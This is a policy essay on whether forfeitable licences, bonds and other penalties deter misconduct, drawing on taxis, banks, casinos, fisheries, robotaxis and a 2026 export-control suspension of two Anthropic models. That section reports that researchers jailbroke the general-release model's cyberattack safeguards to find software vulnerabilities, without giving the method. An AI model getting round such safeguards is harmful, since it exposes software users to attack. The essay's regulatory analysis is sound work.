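Under the Haas Act, taxi licences renewed automatically, so an owner kept the medallion unless officials took action against it. There is little sign that they often did. Jackson and Schneider (2010), in *Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?*, mention that the industry had schemes to suspend or revoke licences for repeated violations, but that these had typically not been enforced. They don't specify whether the schemes applied to medallions, drivers' own licences or both.

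Owners regularly faced much smaller penalties. If a driver kept poor trip records, failed to display a required item or let the cab get into bad condition, the owner paid a fine of $25 to $100. Medallions were then selling for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $100 fine is about 0.03% of the price of a $300,000 medallion, and the city could have collected it even if the owner had no medallion.

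New York may have been stricter with drivers. A driver needs a personal licence as well as access to a medallion, and the city set limits on the penalty points a driver could collect for traffic offences. A crash study by Schaller Consulting reported that crashes involving taxis and livery cars fell by 30% between 1999 and 2004, and attributed the decline to these limits. Crashes may also have fallen for other reasons. If the study is right, though, drivers responded to the threat of losing a licence they couldn't sell, because they needed it to earn a living. A limit on penalty points is also easier to enforce than a ban on detours, since the police have already recorded the offences.

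### Leasing separates the driver from the medallion

Gallick and Sisk assume in their example that the driver owns the medallion. Driver ownership was becoming less common in New York when they wrote, and Schaller and Gilbert describe three stages in this change.

Fleet owners had traditionally paid their drivers a share of each day's fares. In 1979 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission legalised leasing, in which the driver pays a flat fee for the cab and keeps whatever he takes. By the mid-1980s nearly all fleet drivers were leasing. Leasing then spread to the minifleets, small companies in which two drivers jointly owned two medallions. In 1981 shareholders drove most of the 4,700 minifleet cabs, but by the end of the decade leasing drivers had replaced nearly all of those shareholders. Individual owners also began leasing out their cabs, and by 1990 owners drove only 52% of individually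 owned cabs. The commission then required anyone who bought an individual medallion from that year on to drive the cab, and the share of these cabs driven by their owners recovered to three-quarters.

Leasing was profitable for owners. The amount a fleet kept from each shift for expenses and profit rose from $33 in 1981 to $57 in 1986, while the driver's total pay, including benefits, fell by 11%.

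Leasing also increased the driver's incentive to cheat. In 1981 a fleet driver on commission kept about 40 cents of each dollar on the meter, so a detour that added $10 to the fare earned him $4. A driver who leases the cab keeps the full $10, and the medallion at risk belongs to somebody else.

An owner who feared losing the medallion could still try to control the driver, but the owner is rarely in the cab, and a driver who leases by the shift may have a different cab every day. The driver's deposit gives the owner little protection. Jackson and Schneider report that the commission capped it at $500 for long-term leases, when replacing a wrecked cab could cost $28,000. Owners could refuse to lease to a bad driver again, and they had many others to choose from. The Heritage Foundation's *Taxicab Medallion Systems*, which is critical of the medallion system, says that more than 50,000 licensed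 drivers in New York competed to lease about 13,400 medallions. But Schaller and Gilbert put a leasing driver's take-home pay at only $65 to $84 a day, without health insurance or a pension, so losing the job may not have been much of a threat.

AI developers have a similar division between the shareholders, who own the licence, and the staff who run the tests.

### Accidents and violations of owners and lessees

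If having something to lose makes drivers more careful, owner-drivers should have better records than lessees. Schneider (2010) tested this in *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts* with data on all long-term lessees and owner-drivers of New York taxis. He concluded that the lessees' weaker incentives explained a sizable fraction of their accidents, driving violations and failed vehicle inspections.

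The main difficulty is that careful people may be more likely to buy a taxi. Schneider addressed this with an instrumental-variables analysis, which relies on an outside factor that affects whether a person owns a cab but should not otherwise affect how he drives. He also compared the same drivers before and after they switched from leasing to owning. This comparison removes the effect of permanent differences in character, although a driver might buy a cab when he is becoming more careful anyway.

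Jackson and Schneider's working paper gives an idea of the size of the difference. They counted the summonses the city issued to drivers for breaking taxi rules, such as the ban on refusing passengers. The lessees in their main sample received about 0.36 summonses each in six months. Among drivers with similar experience, owner-drivers received 0.12 fewer than lessees who rented from an owner born in a different country, a reduction of roughly a third. Jackson and Schneider call this comparison only suggestive because it doesn't correct for differences between the people who buy cabs and those who lease them.

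Even if owning made drivers more careful, the reason may have been the car. An owner-driver pays for his own brakes, dents and insurance, which gives him a good reason to drive gently even if the city never suspends anybody. Some New York drivers rented a medallion but owned the car, and they could help to separate the two effects:

| Driver | Who owns the medallion | Who owns the car | What the driver loses if the city suspends the cab |
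|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-driver | The driver | The driver | The return on the medallion and the car |
| Driver with his own car | Somebody else | The driver | The return on the car, and work until he rents another medallion |
| Lessee | Somebody else | Somebody else | Work until he rents another cab |

If owner-drivers had better records than drivers who owned only the car, that would be evidence that the medallion affects behaviour. If those two groups had similar records and both did better than lessees, the car would be the more likely explanation. Refusals and overcharging are a better test of Gallick and Sisk's theory than accidents or failed inspections, which cost the car's owner money; refusing a passenger does not damage the car.

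Jackson and Schneider mainly studied whether drivers behave better when they lease from someone from their own country of birth. They compared the records of the same drivers over time, including 58 who switched into or out of such an arrangement. They also used the fact that a driver who lives on the same block as an owner from his country is more likely to lease from a compatriot. With these methods, they estimated that leasing from a compatriot reduced a driver's summonses by about 0.25 to 0.32 over six months. The published version, Jackson and Schneider (2011), describes the improvement as almost half a standard deviation, which is large. A simple comparison of the two groups gives a reduction of only 0.09, so the larger figures depend heavily on the statistical corrections. Because the effect was stronger where more of the owner's neighbours came from the same country, Jackson and Schneider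 suspect that drivers feared punishment by the community.

This shows that an owner's losses can influence a driver who has no money at stake, if the owner has some power over him. But the influence seems to have been limited to what the owner cared about. The improvement was clearest for offences that also brought the owner a fine, such as missing items and faulty equipment. Refusals of passengers did not clearly fall, although the data included only 118 of them, so a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed. This is what one would expect if owners did not seriously fear losing the medallion over a refused passenger.

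### Medallions bought with borrowed money

Even an owner who drives the cab may have little of his own money in the medallion. Suppose it is worth $700,000 and he owes $600,000 on it (the figures are invented). If the city revokes the medallion, he loses $100,000 and the lender loses the other $600,000. With a 1% chance of revocation, his expected loss is $1,000, compared with $7,000 for an owner who owes nothing on his.

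This assumes that the lender can take only the medallion. If the driver has signed a personal guarantee, the lender can also pursue his other property. If he has $200,000 of equity in a house, for example, revocation costs him $300,000 and the lender $400,000. A guarantee can therefore restore part of the driver's stake, but only up to the value of what he owns.

Lenders were well established in the New York taxi trade. The Heritage Foundation says that owner-drivers typically made a large down payment on a medallion and borrowed the rest. Schaller and Gilbert show how loans lengthened when prices rose. Before a fare increase in 1987, a medallion cost $100,000 and buyers took seven-year loans. Afterwards, the price was $125,000, but the loans ran for ten years, so the monthly payment was still $1,490.

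A lender with $600,000 at risk has an interest in the driver's conduct, as a surety does. It could refuse to lend to people with bad records or charge them more. It could also decide that revocation was too unlikely to justify screening borrowers, and lobby against any regulator who did revoke medallions.

### Selling before the penalty

An owner who expects to lose a medallion would want to sell it first. If he sells it for $700,000 and pays a broker 5%, he loses $35,000 instead of $700,000. New York's 1937 law seems to have allowed this. Its only condition for transferring a licence was that the city approve the new owner's qualifications, which did not cover the seller's record. However, a regulator that has to approve a sale can also delay it, and later rules may have been stricter.

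Gallick and Sisk mention medallion brokers in a footnote, as a protection for owners against unscrupulous regulators. An owner who can sell quickly can escape an official who makes threats to extract a bribe, but he can also escape an honest one. A freeze on sales during an investigation prevents both, so it should probably have a time limit and require some evidence of a violation at the start.

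If a penalty stays with a medallion after a sale, buyers will check the seller's record and pay less for a medallion with an open case. The seller then bears the expected penalty through the lower price, as long as buyers can find out about the case.

### The collapse after 2014

New York medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014. By 2018 the price had fallen below $200,000, mainly because companies such as Uber and Lyft offered app-booked rides in cars that did not need a medallion.

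The medallion gave its owners only the exclusive right to pick up passengers who hailed a cab in the street, while other hire cars could take bookings. Booked cars had already won much of the airport business by the early 1990s. Schaller and Gilbert cite a survey of New Yorkers travelling from Manhattan to Kennedy airport, in which 42% went by booked car and 16% by taxi. Ride-hailing apps later made booking a car about as quick as hailing one, so the exclusive right lost much of its value even though the city had not taken it away.

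An owner who had borrowed $600,000 against a $700,000 medallion would have owed $400,000 more than it was worth once the price fell to $200,000. Any money from selling it would have gone to the lender, so revocation would not have deprived him of sale proceeds. He would still have lost whatever he earned from the cab after making his loan payments, and if he had personally guaranteed the loan, the lender could still have pursued his other property. Many drivers were in serious financial trouble by then, and some lost their medallions to lenders without having broken any rule.

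Wyman (2017) asks in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* whether cities should compensate taxi operators for such losses. In 2023 New York State's highest court rejected claims against New York City by people who had bought medallions from it shortly before the crash, finding that the city had not guaranteed their value. A government can therefore sell a licence for a high price and later allow competition that destroys most of its value. Buyers who know this will pay less, so from the start they will have less to lose if the licence is forfeited.

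The city eventually helped drivers through a scheme it agreed with a major lender in 2021. Lenders reduced many drivers' loans to $200,000, of which the city paid $30,000 and guaranteed the remaining $170,000. But the guarantee also gave the city, as regulator, a reason not to revoke these drivers' medallions. If a driver lost his medallion and stopped paying, the city might have to pay the lender itself.

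Medallion prices fell by more than 80% within a few years, but the collapse is not a good test of whether a medallion's value affects conduct, because ride-hailing apps changed much else at the same time. Taxi drivers had fewer customers and more reason to overcharge the ones they had, while passengers who disliked taxis could easily go elsewhere. A rise in violations would therefore not show that lower medallion prices were to blame.

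### San Francisco's unsaleable medallions

San Francisco tried a different arrangement in 1978, when its voters approved Proposition K. The city issued taxi permits to working drivers from a waiting list. Holders had to drive, and they could not sell the permit or leave it to their children. When they stopped driving, the permit went back to the city. The city began to allow sales in 2010.

Such a permit had no resale value, but its holder could still make money by driving the cab and leasing it to other drivers for the remaining shifts. Suppose that the permit brings in $25,000 a year more than the holder could earn without it, and that the discount rate is 10% (again, invented figures). If he could sell the permit and buyers expected the income to last for ever, it would be worth $250,000. If he can't sell it, losing it costs him about $154,000 when he has ten years left to work and about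 $43,000 when he has two.

The unsaleable permit therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as the holder approaches retirement, while a saleable one keeps its full value until it is sold. But a holder can't sell an unsaleable permit to escape a penalty, and is less likely to borrow heavily against it because a lender can't seize and resell it. The requirement to drive also keeps the permit with someone who works in the cab for at least part of the week. A city could offset the late-career weakness by paying a lump sum to holders who retire with a clean record. In the example, a promised payment of $250,000 in two years would be worth about $207,000 today and would bring the stake back up to $250,000.

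## Whether regulators will take a valuable licence away

A regulator might be unwilling to revoke a frontier AI developer's licence because of the disruption it would cause. Passengers would hardly notice if New York revoked one of its roughly 13,400 taxi medallions, but there are only a few frontier developers, and millions of people could lose a service they use for work if one lost its licence. The company's staff, lenders and suppliers would also lose money, and the regulator would face a lawsuit and complaints from politicians. If a company expects the regulator to let it off, it has little reason to fear revocation, however much its licence is worth.

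Before a violation, the regulator wants the company to believe that it will lose its licence if it breaks the rules. After a violation, revocation can't undo what happened, and the regulator gains only if revocation removes a continuing danger or makes other companies more careful. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the general problem with houses on a flood plain. A government may announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but people who build there know that it will protect them once the houses are standing.

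Suppose that revoking a developer's licence would cost customers, workers and lenders $3 billion, and would deter two later violations with an expected harm of $1 billion each (invented figures). The regulator would do less damage by leaving the licence in place, and the company can work this out too.

A licence that is worth more to its holder may be harder to revoke. Capping the number of licences makes them expensive, but it also leaves customers with fewer alternatives if one holder has to stop. A holder with $5 billion at stake has good reason to spend $100 million on lawyers and lobbyists. Even when a licence is valuable, though, customers may lose very little from its revocation if another qualified company can take over the service within days.

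### Bank charters

Economists have studied the value of licences most closely in banking, where the licence to operate is called a charter. Researchers usually measure a charter's value by how far the bank's market value exceeds the value in its accounts.

Banks need this kind of discipline because deposit insurance encourages them to gamble. Insured depositors get their money back if the bank fails, so they don't demand higher interest from a risky bank. If every bank also pays the same insurance premium, the owners keep the profit from a successful gamble while the insurer bears much of the loss from a failed one.

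Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance had worked well for most of its fifty years but ran into trouble in the early 1980s. He hypothesised that growing competition had made bank charters less valuable. Banks then had less to lose from failure, so they bought riskier assets and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. His data, described in a 1988 working paper of the same title, covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with a higher market value relative to the value recorded in their accounts held more capital. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk considered them safer.

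This supports the idea that a valuable licence makes its holder more careful, but doesn't prove it. Good managers may make a bank both valuable and safe, in which case the charter would not be the cause of its safety.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) set out the reasoning in a model, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. Each year a bank chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return but pays the owners more if it succeeds. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank and the owners lose all future profits. The bank stays prudent when

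extra profit from gambling this year ≤ chance that the gamble fails × present value of the charter.

This is the earlier condition *g* ≤ *pF*, with *p* now the probability of failure instead of detection. Suppose that gambling brings an extra $30 million and has a 10% chance of failing, and that the charter is worth $400 million. The expected loss is $40 million, so the bank stays prudent. But if the owners expect the regulator to rescue them in half of failures, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the bank gambles.

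In the model, making owners put up more of their own money also has a drawback. It gives them more to lose in the current year, but capital costs more than deposits, so the requirement reduces future profits and makes the charter less valuable. Hellmann and colleagues suggest combining capital requirements with a limit on the interest banks pay depositors, which keeps the charter valuable at the depositors' expense.

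Later studies partly support Keeley. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) found that American bank holding companies with more valuable franchises held more capital and took less risk. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005), which covered 1986 to 2003, found that this effect was strong in the earlier years, when charters were worth relatively little on average, and weaker later, although charters had become much more valuable.

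Furlong and Kwan think the likely reason is that banks had more capital by then and that investors and supervisors had begun to discipline them in other ways. The largest banks may also have stopped expecting to lose their charters. The ten largest bank holding companies held 35% of the industry's assets in 1992 and 61% in 2004. A 1991 law required regulators to intervene earlier as a bank's capital fell, but it also let them protect all of a bank's creditors if its failure would seriously harm the economy. Using this exception required two-thirds majorities at two agencies and the Treasury secretary's approval. Furlong and Kwan note that the exception may have made investors more confident of a rescue.

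The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is clearer evidence of regulators' reluctance. Savings and loan associations specialised in mortgage lending, and many were insolvent by the early 1980s. The federal fund that insured their deposits didn't have enough money to pay off the depositors, so regulators let hundreds of them stay open. Many took larger risks, since their owners had nothing left to lose. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. An AI regulator wouldn't have to repay depositors, but revoking a company's licence might still do too much harm if hospitals and government departments depended on its models.

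Bank charters are also an imperfect guide because regulators usually close a bank for running out of capital, when its owners have already lost most of their money. A regulator that revoked an AI developer's licence for falsifying a safety test might be shutting down a highly profitable business.

### Crown Melbourne

In 2019, journalists reported on links between the casino operator Crown Melbourne and organised crime. An inquiry in New South Wales found its parent company's Sydney subsidiary unsuitable to run a casino there. Victoria then appointed a royal commission with powers to demand documents and question witnesses. In October 2021, the commission found Crown Melbourne unsuitable to hold its licence.

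From 2012 to 2016 Crown let customers charge gambling money to Chinese bank cards and recorded the payments as hotel services. About A$160 million passed through this scheme, which brought Crown an estimated A$32 million in revenue. The commission also found that Crown had failed to stop money laundering, underpaid tax and let people with gambling problems play for very long periods. The state gambling regulator oversaw the casino throughout.

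Even so, the commission advised against cancelling the licence immediately, because this would harm the state's economy and people who had done nothing wrong. More than 10,000 people worked at the site. The government instead appointed a special manager to oversee the casino for two years, with access to its records and the power to direct its management. Crown would then lose the licence automatically unless the regulator was satisfied that the company had become suitable to hold it. In March 2024 the regulator decided that Crown was suitable, and the company kept its licence.

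Crown was fined for its conduct. The maximum fine under the state's casino law had been A$1 million, far less than Crown's revenue from the card scheme. Parliament raised the maximum to A$100 million, and the regulator then fined Crown a total of A$250 million for several sets of breaches. The Federal Court ordered Crown to pay another A$450 million for breaching anti-money-laundering law at its Melbourne and Perth casinos.

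Yet investors don't seem to have expected the company to lose its licences. The investment firm Blackstone first offered A$11.85 a share for Crown's parent company in March 2021. By January 2022, after the commission's finding, it was offering A$13.10, though hopes of a recovery from the pandemic may explain much of the increase. The main shareholder sold his 37% stake for more than A$3 billion. The supervision may well have improved the casino, but other licence holders could reasonably conclude that a large employer will get a second chance.

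### Carlos Rafael's fishing permits

Carlos Rafael owned one of the largest fishing fleets in New England, with dozens of vessels and federal permits. The permits were limited in number, and buyers would pay for them. From 2012 to early 2016, he falsely reported the species or quantity of about 780,000 pounds of fish. He often reported fish with low catch limits as haddock, which had a high limit.

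Tax investigators uncovered the scheme in 2015, after Rafael had put his business up for sale. They visited him posing as criminals who wanted to buy it, and to justify his price he told them about his unrecorded cash sales and explained how he mislabelled the fish. Inspectors checking his catch had not uncovered the scheme. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Prosecutors asked the court to take 13 vessels with their permits, but the judge ordered him to forfeit only four.

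The federal fisheries agency then barred the cooperative that Rafael's boats belonged to from fishing for cod, haddock and similar species. This kept boats in port and put crews out of work, although most had not been charged with anything. In 2019 Rafael settled the agency's civil case. He paid a penalty of about $3 million, agreed to leave commercial fishing permanently, and had to sell his remaining vessels and permits to buyers the agency approved by the end of 2020.

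The forced sale removed the offender without closing the fishery, and crews could work for the new owners. But Rafael kept the proceeds. Blue Harvest, a company backed by private equity, paid about $19 million for a dozen of his vessels and their permits. Such a sale costs the owner the difference between the price and what the business was worth to him, which may be small if several buyers compete. Blue Harvest then filed for bankruptcy in 2023, so approving a buyer as qualified doesn't guarantee that the service will last.

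### Cruise's robotaxi permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that the staff did not mention the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted in an agreement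 with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to a federal safety agency, and paid $500,000.

The suspension harmed Cruise far more than the fine did. The company stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent roughly $10 billion. General Motors cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition, so the suspension probably wasn't the only reason.

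California could act within three weeks partly because few people depended on Cruise. The company had only a few hundred cars in the city, and passengers could take a taxi or a robotaxi from its rival Waymo. Smith and Wansley argue in *Regulating Robotaxis* that new requirements will become harder to impose as robotaxis become more widespread and popular. They report that Waymo now provides more than 400,000 trips a week. Suspending a service of that size would be a harder decision.

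### NextWave and the bankruptcy courts

The law may prevent a regulator from cancelling a licence even when the regulator is willing to. In 1996 NextWave bid about $4.7 billion for licences to use radio frequencies for mobile phones. It paid a tenth at the start and owed the rest to the Federal Communications Commission in instalments. In 1998 it filed for bankruptcy and missed its payments, and the commission declared that the licences had been cancelled automatically under their terms.

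The commission easily discovered the breach because it was the creditor. It also had a strong financial reason to enforce the rule, since bids came to nearly $16 billion when it auctioned the frequencies again in 2001. But in *FCC v. NextWave* (2003) the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the cancellation was illegal. The bankruptcy code bars a government from revoking a licence solely because a bankrupt company has failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. The commission argued that it had a regulatory reason for insisting on payment, but the court held that this made no difference. NextWave kept the licences and sold some of them, and in 2004 Verizon Wireless agreed to buy the company for $3 billion.

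The ruling doesn't protect a company that loses its licence for breaking safety rules, but it could matter if a regulator fined an AI developer and then revoked its licence only because the fine was unpaid. It is safer to make the safety breach itself the legal ground for revocation.

### Eighteen days without two Anthropic models

The closest AI case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop it helping with cyberattacks. A small group of partners got Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

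On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the government. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

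The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and on a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technology. The essay casts doubt on whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the responsible bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

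Anthropic lost sales and standing with customers, but the size of the loss is hard to estimate. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $11.6 billion. At that rate, all of its products brought in about $2.3 billion in 18 days. The lost sales were probably much smaller, because the two models had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use the older ones.

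Some of the harm fell on customers. Legion LegalTech, a small legal-technology company, sued the government, claiming that each day without Fable reduced its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion dropped the case when access returned, so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's note, warned that companies might have to find and redirect every internal tool that used the models.

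Both sides had reasons to settle. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* argued that Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public added to the pressure on the company. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

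Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had revealed no dangerous ability unique to Fable, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified lifting the controls by citing Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release procedures, and report malicious activity.

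Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason for the order was the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models. The order was not a forfeiture for breach, because the department did not say that Anthropic had broken a safety rule, and Anthropic had no saleable licence to lose. The final letter came closer to penalising a breach, because the department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. But Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

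The episode shows that the US government will interrupt a valuable AI product at short notice, at least when the product is three days old. It is much weaker evidence that a government would keep such a product off the market for a year. The suspension may have ended quickly because a long one would have been too costly, or only because the original evidence was weak and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Anthropic takes the threat of a repeat seriously. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warns investors in its share prospectus that similar actions could happen in future.

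### Penalties that regulators will use

A regulator can make its threat more credible by using penalties that do less damage to other people. Suppose a developer's licence is worth $5 billion and a given breach has a 20% chance of being discovered and proved. The table shows how a smaller penalty could deter more than revocation if the regulator is more willing to impose it (all figures are invented).

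| Penalty | Company's loss | Chance that the regulator imposes it after proving a breach | Expected loss from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | $5 billion | 2% | $20 million |
| Forced sale at a 20% discount | $1 billion | 30% | $60 million |
| Forfeiture of a tenth of the licence's value | $500 million | 60% | $60 million |
| One-month suspension | $100 million | 80% | $16 million |

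A regulator can suspend part of a licence rather than all of it. Before the October accident, California had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. An AI regulator could stop a developer from releasing new models while existing customers keep the old ones. This would hurt a company that is competing closely with its rivals and disturb its customers very little. Blocking new releases wouldn't help if the danger came from a model already in use. Short suspensions are also weak penalties. For a New York taxi owner, a short suspension would cost little compared with the price of a medallion.

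Under partial forfeiture, the company would keep its licence but pay the regulator a share of the licence's value. The main difficulty is agreeing on that value if nobody has sold a frontier licence recently. A performance bond avoids this problem and is easier to use, since the regulator takes money and the service continues. If licences cover a fixed amount of computing power, the regulator could instead confiscate part of the company's allowance and auction it.

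A regulator can appoint an outside manager to supervise the company while customers and staff carry on as before, as happened at Crown. The manager must understand the business well enough to notice deception. Few people know how to run a frontier AI developer, and most of them have worked for one or own shares in one. Owners who keep their profits during the supervision may also see it as a tolerable penalty.

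The regulator could order the owners to sell the licence to a qualified buyer and keep part of the price as a penalty. If a $5 billion licence fetches $4 billion and the state takes half, the owners lose $3 billion. Lenders may have a claim on the proceeds, which would reduce the owners' loss. The most likely buyers are the other frontier developers, so the sale could leave even fewer competitors. To keep the service running, the buyer would also need the model's weights, the computers and many of the engineers, who could refuse to move.

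A law can make a penalty automatic for a specified breach, so that the regulator doesn't have to choose between its reputation and the company's customers. This works best when the breach is easy to establish, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. It is risky when the facts are open to dispute, such as whether a safety test was thorough enough, because an error then leads straight to a penalty. Companies may also adjust the figure that triggers the penalty. Furlong and Kwan report that problems in measuring capital and risk weakened the rules for early intervention in banks. Legislators can also add an exception for companies that are too important to close, as they did for banks.

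Combining these penalties seems better than relying on one. A regulator could first require a fixed payment, then stop new releases, and force a sale if the breaches continue. It would revoke the licence only if no safe owner wanted to buy the company. Mandiner reported that Representative Ted Lieu has proposed a bill with a similar range of responses to AI incidents, from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

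### What due process requires

In the United States, the government may not take property without due process of law. The Supreme Court applied this to driving licences in *Bell v. Burson* (1971), because people may need a licence to earn a living. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), how much process a holder is due depends on how much the holder stands to lose, how likely an error is with and without further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. A developer with billions of dollars at stake and a technical dispute over its safety tests could expect a thorough hearing.

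A regulator can sometimes suspend a licence before holding a full hearing. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the state could do this before a full hearing because it had good grounds for suspicion, but required a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI regulator could probably also suspend a model that seemed dangerous and hold the hearing promptly afterwards.

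Federal law also generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency can skip this step if the breach was wilful or if public health or safety requires it. After the Anthropic order, four House members from both parties asked about similar protections in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when the government first raised its concerns, whether it had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

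A separate judge gives a company more protection but slows the regulator. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated later in 2026 would let only a federal judge in Washington suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A compromise would let the regulator impose a short suspension itself, perhaps for 14 days, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The regulator could also freeze sales of the licence for the same period.

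The size of the penalty can also be a problem, because the US constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. A forfeitable stake could face the same objection, since it has to be many times the gain from a violation if detection is rare. Courts may treat the revocation of a licence more leniently than a fine if its purpose is to protect the public. A licence that states from the start which breaches lead to which losses would also be easier to defend.

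European law similarly requires the revocation of a licence to be proportionate. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), a case about a restaurant that lost its permit to serve alcohol, the European Court of Human Rights treated the economic interests connected with the permit as protected possessions. It found the revocation severe but proportionate, but held that Sweden had violated the owner's rights by not letting a court review it.

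## Performance bonds and what they have achieved

When a regulator takes a company's performance bond, the company can stay open and its customers keep their service, so the regulator has less reason to hesitate than it would if it had to revoke a valuable licence. American regulators have used bonds for decades in mining and in oil and gas, mainly to make companies clean up their sites. A worn-out mine or well earns nothing and costs money to clean up, so its owner is strongly tempted to walk away.

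### From posting a bond to getting it back

A legislature or regulator sets the amount of the bond before work starts. Under federal coal law, the regulator estimates what it would have to pay someone else to restore the land. Texas uses a simpler formula for oil and gas companies, based on the number and depth of their wells.

The company then posts cash or finds a surety. Most prefer a surety because it leaves their cash free. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that 97% of bonded Texas operators used a surety or a bank's letter of credit, which works in much the same way. The yearly fee was typically 1% to 2.5% of the bond, but companies with weak finances or poor safety records could pay more than 10% to 15%.

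Before signing, the surety looks at the company's assets and accident record. It may also monitor the company's precautions or demand collateral, sometimes from the owners' other property. A surety that expects to get its money back can charge little.

The regulator normally declares the breach, and the company can contest it. If the claim succeeds, the regulator draws on the cash or the surety pays, up to the amount of the bond. A surety that pays then seeks repayment from the company. A company that meets its obligations gets the bond back, often in stages. A coal regulator can return up to 60% once the company has filled in and regraded the mine, but must keep some of the bond until new plants have been growing for at least five years, or ten in dry regions.

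### When a surety weakens the incentive

Suppose an AI developer posts a $100 million surety bond, and a breach has a 10% chance of leading to forfeiture (invented figures). If the surety can recover everything from the developer, the developer's expected loss is $10 million, the same as with a cash bond. If the developer has only $20 million left when the bond is forfeited, its expected loss falls to $2 million and the surety bears the other $8 million.

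The surety can restore the incentive by charging for the risk. If it can see that one developer is likely to break the rules and another isn't, it will charge the first about $8 million more, or refuse to bond it. But if it can't tell them apart, it charges both the same fee, and neither saves anything by complying. In Boomhower's model, such a fee acts like a tax, driving some firms out of business without making the others more careful.

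A surety could easily read an AI developer's accounts but would find the developer's safety tests much harder to judge, so it would probably base its fee mainly on the developer's finances. That works well enough if the developer is rich, because the surety can recover from the developer whatever it pays out on the bond, but it leaves a poor developer with little to lose.

### Texas's bond requirement

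The best evidence that bonds work comes from Texas, where more than 5,000 firms produced oil or gas in 2001. Most had revenue of less than $1 million a year, and fines had little effect on them. Boomhower cites a review that found Texas had collected only about a third of the $5.2 million in penalties it had recently imposed on the industry. Most of the rest could not be collected because the companies had closed and had no assets.

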